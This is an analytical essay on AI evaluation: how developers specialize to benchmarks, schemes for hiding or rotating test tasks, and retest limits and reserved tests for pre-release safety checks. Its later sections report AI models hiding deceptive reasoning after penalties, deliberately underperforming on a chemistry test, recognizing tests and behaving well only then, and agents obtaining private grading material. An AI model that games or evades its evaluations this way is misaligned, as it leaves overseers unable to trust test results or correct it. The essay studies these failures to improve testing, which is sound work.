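Truong and colleagues therefore state their guarantee in terms of the developer's beliefs. The loss to society is at most 4B times the distance between those beliefs and the true weights μ. B is the largest possible difference between two systems' scores on any one task, and the distance is the share of probability the developer would have to move to make its beliefs match μ. The guarantee is loose, since it allows a loss of 67 points for the developer with the 40/10 split, when the actual loss is about three.

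### What repeated tests give away

A score from a single task is too noisy for a leaderboard, so the evaluator will want to average scores over k tasks drawn each round. If a system's scores on the known tasks have variance σ², the average has a variance of about σ²/k. But if developers see which tasks were drawn, they gradually learn what the evaluator tends to test.

In the model, the developer starts with correct beliefs about what people need and holds them as firmly as if they came from |F| observations. Each drawn task then counts as one more observation. After t rounds, the draws make up a share kt/(kt + |F|) of the developer's beliefs, and the loss to society is at most

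4B · kt / (kt + |F|).

With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 drawn per round, this reaches half its maximum of 4B after 50 rounds. Drawing five per round instead reduces that to a fifth of the maximum but quadruples the variance of the score.

These fractions are a better measure of how much the developer has learned than of the damage. No two systems differ by more than B on any task, so the loss can never exceed B, and the bound gives no information once developers have seen more than a third as many tasks as F contains. That happens in round 17 at 20 tasks per round and in round 67 at five. The bound also assumes the worst about the test's coverage. If the evaluator drew tasks in proportion to μ, developers who learned the pattern would learn what people need.

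Truong and colleagues study a single developer. The table shows calculations that extend their formula to ten developers who each get a separate draw and tell one another what they drew. The standard errors are based on an assumed standard deviation of 20 points in a system's scores across tasks. The last column applies the learned beliefs to the four-skill example, where the test covers only two skills and the largest possible loss from specializing is about 15 points.

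| Tasks per developer per round | Developers sharing | Share of beliefs from draws after 50 rounds | Standard error of one score | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 8.9 points | 1 point |
| 20 | 1 | 50% | 4.5 points | 5 points |
| 5 | 10 | 71% | 8.9 points | 9 points |
| 20 | 10 | 91% | 4.5 points | 13 points |

At five tasks per round, the ten developers learn as much in five rounds as one developer learns in 50. The evaluator can avoid this by giving every developer the same five tasks within a round. Sharing then adds nothing, and the comparison between systems becomes more precise. However, all ten have to take the test before anyone can pass the tasks on.

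### Adding what the test has missed

Drawing test tasks at random from the same known set only delays specialization. To restore the incentive over time, the evaluator has to find neglected tasks and add them to the test. Truong and colleagues suggest looking in user complaints, incident reports and audits of the test's coverage. In their model, each round of correction moves a share ρ of the test's weight to newly discovered gaps.

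Correction brings the test closer to what people need and makes old observations obsolete. If k tasks are drawn per round and the correction rate is ρ, what a developer has learned never amounts to more than about k/ρ tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks, 20 drawn per round and a correction rate of 10%, that limit is 200 tasks, so the draws never make up more than 17% of the developer's beliefs. Without correction, their share would approach 100%. Some loss remains if the corrections don't match real needs.

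The team tested this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They estimated eight underlying skills from 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions, then simulated a developer dividing a fixed capacity among those skills, using a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew only four of the skills, which left it with 90 of the tasks.

When the simulated evaluator published its tasks, the outcome stayed well below the best possible, no matter how many tasks it published. When it drew tasks at random instead, a developer who knew all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible outcome. Over repeated rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks. With correction rates of 10% and 20%, the loss rose at first and then fell.

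Over 200 rounds, the total loss varied by a factor of about 90 or more across the settings Truong and colleagues tried. It was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated them, and they say many benchmarks work this way by default. Their formula for the best number of tasks per round gave about 10 at a correction rate of 1% and about 12 at 10%, while the simulation did best with 3 and 34. The formula is therefore a rough guide at most, although at 10% the total loss changed little over a wide range of task numbers.

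No real developer took part, and the simulation assumes that improving one skill takes capacity from another. The correction rates may also be optimistic, because HELM, a well-known collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years while researchers were producing hundreds a year.

### Three schemes in use

Several organizations already hide or replace their test tasks. The table draws on the rules described by *LiveBench*, ARC Prize and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

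| Test | Main protection | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | The team replaces all questions every six months and delays releasing the newest | Anyone, once the team releases the questions |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 110 of 135 games are private, and a new version of the test comes out about once a year | AI companies' servers receive 55 games during testing, under agreements not to keep the data; a few trusted parties have the other 55 |
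| FrontierMath | Epoch AI keeps a holdout from OpenAI, which paid for the test | OpenAI owns the 300 core problems and can see them and their solutions, apart from the holdout |

LiveBench's new questions protect well against memorized answers and overfitting to the sample. But the test covers six broad categories, including math, coding and data analysis, and developers can prepare for those. Replacing the questions limits specialization only if the new ones include new kinds of tasks. LiveBench also scores answers automatically, so it can replace its questions without paying anyone to judge the replies.

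The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, makes puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that private tasks stopped being enough for the first two tests because those tasks resembled the public ones too closely. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on those by the million. The foundation believes this happened, whether by accident or on purpose. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colors, although the prompt never mentioned the code. This shows that the model had learned from ARC material, but that material could have been the public puzzles.

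For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private tasks different from the public ones. The tasks are small games without instructions, and a system's score depends on how many moves it makes compared with human players. Early trials showed that gains from specialization can be narrow. After seeing three of the public games, researchers built a harness, the software that manages a model's notes and moves. It raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it.

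The foundation's official leaderboard therefore excludes harnesses built for the games. At the release in March 2026, the leaderboard's best score was 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, the model had scored 62.7% with a basic harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. The foundation calls this a step change in AI capabilities. It also points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, so even a perfect score leaves many tasks untested.

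The foundation compares scores on public and semi-private tasks to detect overfitting. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system tuned on 120 public puzzles. It scored 76.1% on those and 72.9% on the semi-private set, a difference that chance alone could explain. This is good evidence against overfitting to the public sample, but it cannot rule out specialization in ARC puzzles, which would raise both scores. The comparison is harder to interpret for ARC-AGI-3 because the foundation's paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while its current policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

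OpenAI had far more access to FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, than the other companies tested on it. OpenAI had commissioned the problems from the research group Epoch AI. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* includes a reply in which Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Epoch AI also said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

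Even the holdout may be only partly hidden. The economist Paul Romer wrote in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would see the statements of the holdout's 50 problems but not the solutions. If so, OpenAI could have experts or a strong model solve them in advance, and would know exactly which topics to train for. This doesn't show that OpenAI did so, but a rival without access would have to rely on OpenAI's word.

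### What secrecy costs

A private test is hard for outsiders to check. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Fortune (2026) found that, after publication, OpenAI had briefly changed the scores it listed for two other models, its own GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The figure for Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Readers could see the change, but without access to the problems they could not work out which figure was right.

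A hidden test may also measure something other than its name suggests. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI companies, 51 groups of users and 13 benchmarks. Making all the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on ten of them but widened it on three. A clinical reasoning test, for instance, mostly measured medical knowledge, but its hidden version gave more credit for general reasoning. The simulated companies were stronger at general reasoning, so their scores rose while users were no better served. Secrecy had no consistent effect when the hidden and public versions gave each skill the same weight. The team chose the weights by hand and did not test whether any real benchmark has this problem.

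Organizers can reduce the drawbacks of hidden tasks by publishing everything except the live tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that open procedures can make an organizer accountable without exposing the tasks. ARC Prize publishes its testing software and has an academic panel review its methods. It accepts donations from AI companies but discloses them, gives sponsors no privileged access to private tasks, and bars staff with a personal interest in a company from decisions about that company's results.

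Conflicts of interest are harder to manage when the organizer sells to the companies it ranks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) discusses Scale AI, which ranks models on private tests and listed OpenAI and Cohere among its customers. Such a company has a financial reason to design tests that suit its clients. Bansal and Maini saw no sign of this bias in Scale AI's rankings at the time, but they argue that a private test can favor clients even if everyone is honest. If the same experts write a client's training data and later judge its model, the model will have learned their tastes.

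They simulated this with two AI models in place of two companies' experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies against each other on 805 new prompts. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude chose that copy only 39.1% of the time. On an Arena-style scale, that copy was seven points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 behind when Claude did. AI judges are known to favor their own style, so human experts might show a smaller bias. Keeping the prompts secret would not remove the bias, because the trained model has learned the judge's preferences rather than the test questions.

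AI systems can also get around secrecy without help from a developer's staff. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that AI models exploit loopholes in evaluations, and OpenAI reported that AI agents obtained private grading material in July 2026.

Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and that different organizations handle training and evaluation. For human checks, that means experts who helped train a model don't also judge it. A narrow specialty may not have enough qualified people for both roles.

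## Safety tests before release

A company that does badly on a leaderboard loses some publicity. If its model fails a safety test, the company may have to delay or abandon an expensive product, so it has a much stronger reason to change something and try again.

Some of these tests measure capability, such as whether a model could help someone break into computer systems. Others look for misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what developers and users intended, such as lying to them or sabotaging a task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that developers do most misalignment research themselves or with direct collaborators because they control access to unreleased models.

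### The outside evaluators

The main US government tester is a small center in the Commerce Department. The administration recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that the center would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions whose developers had reduced or removed the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so at least five competing developers have agreed to testing by the same center.

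A June 2026 executive order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a second channel. It sets up a classified test of hacking ability to help the head of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

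The government has since intervened in releases anyway. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily remove Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from public use. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a policy group critical of the administration, argues that companies can no longer treat the program as voluntary.

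The detailed rules are secret. The White House finalized them in August but had not published them a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the rules cover and who has access to them.

Private auditors are about to join the government testers. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says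 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and still release a model before any audit of it is complete.

Nothing in the published pledges stops all six companies from hiring the same firm, or stops a company from choosing an auditor it expects to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI already rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

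Little is publicly known about the evaluators' resources. The government center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. It has lost staff, has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three of its senior officials. The only public figure for how long a government test may take is the 30-day window, which the Congressional Research Service warns may be too short to identify the risks.

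### Feedback and second attempts

Developers learn something from these tests. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of its agreements, and under the executive order, agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Neither document limits how often a company may revise a model and resubmit it, or requires anyone to record the earlier attempts, though the unpublished rules may do so.

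For many flaws, developers should get detailed feedback and a second attempt. If an evaluator finds a prompt that gets past a safeguard, the developer should hear about it and fix the safeguard. Misalignment is harder to handle because tests detect only its symptoms. A developer who changes a model until the symptoms disappear may have removed the misalignment or only hidden it.

### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

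In March 2025, the researcher Matt MacDermott argued that an alignment test keeps its value if developers use it to reject models, but loses that value if they train models to pass it. In his example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, and only 10% of them work. The test is right 90% of the time, both for aligned and for misaligned models.

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models with ideas picked at random. About 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass the safety tests. Of the 900 misaligned models, another 90 pass by mistake. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, five times the starting rate of 10%.

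Now suppose the developer penalizes models during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to get around, so training needs to make only a small adjustment to get a failing misaligned model to pass. All 1,000 models now pass, but still only 100 are aligned, so a model that passes has only a 10% chance of being aligned. Chatbots trained on a reward model's scores go wrong in a similar way.

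MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. One asks strangers on the street to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize, and a passer-by who knows no French looks up the translation.

Some evidence supports the pessimistic half of the argument. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, cite a case in which OpenAI penalized a model for showing deceptive reasoning. The model eventually learned to hide signs of that reasoning but continued the bad behavior.

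Rejecting failed models is expensive, however. With MacDermott's numbers, only 18% of models pass, so a developer needs between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that passes. A developer who can afford only three runs has a 55% chance of having no model to release. Repairing a failed model costs much less than training a new one.

### Changing a failed model and testing it again

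The table is a calculation for the ground between the two cases. It keeps MacDermott's numbers but lets the developer change a failed model lightly and submit it again. The change doesn't affect whether the model is aligned, but it gives a misaligned model a new 10% chance of slipping through. (An aligned model that fails by mistake gets a new 90% chance.)

| Tries allowed | Chance that a misaligned model passes | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
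|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 37% |
| 3 | 27% | 29% |
| 5 | 41% | 21% |
| 10 | 65% | 15% |
| No limit | 100% | 10% |

For three tries, a misaligned model fails every time with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so it passes with probability 0.271. An aligned model almost always passes within three tries. The chance that a passing model is aligned is then

0.1 × 0.999 / (0.1 × 0.999 + 0.9 × 0.271) ≈ 0.29.

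Allowing two retries removes about half of what MacDermott's test adds to the starting rate of 10%. Unlimited retries have the same result as training on the test, even though nobody has made the test part of training.

These figures assume that light changes never repair anything. If each change has a 5% chance of making a misaligned model aligned, a model that passes has a 42% chance of being aligned after up to three tries and 39% after up to ten. If each change has a 10% chance, the same as a new idea picked from the list, the figure is about 52% in both cases. Retests therefore do little harm if the changes address the cause of the failure, but a lot if they address only the symptoms. An evaluator who sees only the new result can't tell which kind of change the developer made.

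### Shared fixes and published passes

Developers can make this worse by sharing changes that worked. Suppose five developers each have one model and up to four tries to pass. On the fourth try, they can copy any change that has already helped a rival's misaligned model pass, though a model that passed on its first try has no change to copy. Without copying, a model that passes has a 24% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 19% if copied changes work half the time, and to 14% if they always work. These figures assume that the developers' chances of having an aligned model are independent.

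Companies can learn from each other's test results without cooperating. Employees change jobs, and researchers publish methods that made their models look safer. An auditor might also recommend a change to one client because another client's model passed after the same change. As the bounds for noisy and limited feedback showed, developers who see only their own pass/fail results have much less information about the tests than developers who pool them.

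Publishing only the passes hides how they came about. If ten developers each test one model with up to three tries, on average 3.4 models pass, and 2.4 of those are misaligned. The public sees three or four approved models and no failures. But the number of earlier failures matters a great deal, on the same assumptions as in the table:

- A model that passes on the first try is aligned with a probability of 50%.
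- One that passes on the second try is aligned with a probability of 10%.
- One that passes on the third is aligned with a probability of about 1%.

Aligned models rarely fail even one safety test, so repeated failures are strong evidence that a model is misaligned, unless the developer has since made a change that could have fixed the misalignment.

A company could get the same misleading effect by trying several auditors. If it privately consulted three auditors whose errors were independent and named only one that passed its model, the 29% figure would again apply to that pass.

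### How far the argument holds

MacDermott's calculation treats training ideas as independent, but ideas for alignment may succeed or fail together because the people who come up with them read the same papers and share the same blind spots. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Training a new model from scratch then helps no more than lightly changing the old one, because if the old model is flawed, the new one will have the same flaw. In this case, a model that passes within three runs has a 29% chance of being aligned, as in the table.

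In a milder case, there is an even chance that 19% of the ideas work or that only 1% do. In that case, a developer who keeps training new models until one passes ends up with an aligned model 38% of the time. MacDermott replies to this objection that tests are useful when some ideas work and others don't, and he doubts that every idea would work even if alignment turned out to be easy. Each failure should also make a developer more pessimistic about the remaining ideas, but rivals can't learn from those failures if companies publish only passes.

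The share of models that are aligned before testing could also be much lower than 10%. MacDermott works out that if 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass a test as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Even if the tests' errors were independent, a model would have to pass seven such tests to raise that probability above 50%. A model that hides its intentions from one test would probably hide them from similar ones too, so seven independent tests may be hard to find.

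A published reply to MacDermott argues that developers should train on some tests instead of saving them. It uses Bayes' rule in the form

odds after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

With MacDermott's numbers, the odds that a model that passes is aligned are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even. The first factor is the odds that a model is aligned before the test, and the second is the ratio of the aligned models' pass rate to the misaligned models' pass rate. Training on the test may reduce the second factor to 1, but it may also raise the first, because the test may push the model toward good behavior before its values have settled. If training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%, the developer would do better than by saving the test, even if every model passed. If aligned models still passed three times as often as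 misaligned ones after the training, the break-even share would be 25%.

The reply also suggests applying some tests early, when a model is still too weak to fake the answers. But some targets would backfire. For example, rewarding a model for admitting few mistakes could favor one that hides its mistakes over an honest one with minor flaws. Both sides rely on invented numbers, and nobody knows how much a given test would raise the share of aligned models. MacDermott's argument is therefore a good reason to keep some tests out of training, but not every measure related to alignment.

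Real developers also use earlier results to decide what to try next, rather than picking ideas at random until one passes. MacDermott acknowledges that this can overfit a test, but he expects it to do far less damage than direct training, as is usually the case in machine learning. The studies of ImageNet and Kaggle support his expectation, but their tests had thousands of items and objective labels.

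### Models that recognize a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does after release. Kovařík and colleagues show how much this assumption matters using the example of an AI system that writes code. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that the system is misaligned. If it is, it writes insecure code in 1% of tasks. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the system only if all the code is secure.

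Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a company runs 1,000 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of exposing a misaligned system. If the system can't tell tests from real work, a misaligned one passes them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, and the chance that a passing system is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned system behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, only the tests it doesn't recognize are useful. If it recognizes half of them, 500 useful tests remain, and a passing system has a 0.7% chance of being misaligned. That chance rises to 27% if it recognizes 90% of the tests, and to 47% if it recognizes 99%. If it recognizes every test, it always passes, and the chance stays at 50%.

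A model can also use this ability to hide what it can do. CSIS describes an experiment in which a model taking a chemistry test read that it would not be released if it scored too well, and decided to get some questions wrong. Kovařík and colleagues cite a similar test in which Claude 3.7 first planned to give wrong answers about biology, then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics and answered correctly. If a model has worked out what the evaluators want, a good result can be as hard to interpret as a bad one.

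A system can come to behave differently in tests without deliberate reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment with digital organisms that evolved in a computer. To prevent fast replication, the experimenters checked replication rates in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all others. This is a worrying precedent for developers who repeatedly change and retest a system, since evolution also makes small changes and keeps whatever passes.

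An AI system can still recognize a safety test when the test's content is secret. Drawing tasks at random from a hidden pool discourages developers from specializing, but the system can still recognize the test if all the tasks have the same artificial style. Developers who share an evaluator may face the same style, and test transcripts that reach the web can end up in the training data of later models.

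The think tank CSIS recommends more realistic tests, in which models have tools, memory and long tasks. If a model can't distinguish a test from real use, it can't behave well only during the test. CSIS also recommends monitoring models after release, because no evaluator can test every situation in advance.

### Retest limits, reserved tests and records

A cap on retests is the easiest protection to put in place. With MacDermott's numbers, cutting the limit from ten tries to three raises the probability that a passing model is safe from 15% to 29%. But the evaluator has to define what counts as the same model, or a company could change its model slightly, rename it and restart the count. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* notes that cheap adjustments after the main training can change a model's capabilities, and calls for evaluators to detect the important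 ones. Such checks would also show whether a company had altered a model after it passed.

A cap doesn't stop a company from practicing in private. If it knows roughly what the auditor will test, it can build a copy of the test, train against the copy as often as it likes, and then pass the official version on the first try.

Reserved tests protect better against rehearsal. The evaluator uses one set of tests to help the developer find and fix problems, and keeps another for a single final decision. Suppose the reserved test is also right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the first test's. A model that passes the reserved test then has a 61% probability of being aligned if it passed the first test within ten tries, and a 79% probability if it needed at most three. Even if the model was trained directly on the first test, the probability is 50%.

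The two tests need to be of different kinds. If half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, the 79% drops to 42%. A model that has learned to recognize its evaluators' style would probably pass both.

The reserved test also stops protecting against overfitting if the developer can retake it, so each failure uses up one test. Companies release models at different times, so testing them all at once is hard. If the first company tested learns what the reserved test contains, later ones may find out too. Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of new tests or a way to keep the contents from every developer, which looks difficult for a center with $10 million a year.

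Companies have made few firm public commitments to keep tests out of training. The White House's list of pledges contains no such rule. OpenAI's promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems it had paid for was only verbal, according to Epoch AI. The six companies could include such a rule, and a list of the tests it covers, in their internal standards, which are due by January 31, 2027.

Logging attempts would take little work and would let evaluators interpret a pass properly. A useful log would include failed and abandoned models, internal tests, results from other auditors, and what the developer changed after each failure. A pass on the second try is much weaker evidence of safety if the developer changed the model's tone of voice than if it retrained the model with a different method. The new internal safety teams could keep these logs and the auditors could check them, though a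 company might still leave out an informal trial.

Deciding how much to tell a developer after a failure is harder. Suppose a detailed report helps the developer hide the symptoms and raises a misaligned model's chance of passing each retry from 10% to 30%. The probability that a model that passes within three tries is aligned then falls from 29% to 17%. If the report also gives each change a 10% chance of repairing the model, that probability is 34%, slightly higher than with no details. Evaluators could give full details about flaws that the developer can find and verify, such as a broken safeguard, and report only a pass or fail on the reserved alignment test. But a developer who learns only that the model failed may not know what to repair, and would then have to choose between an expensive new training run and more guesses.
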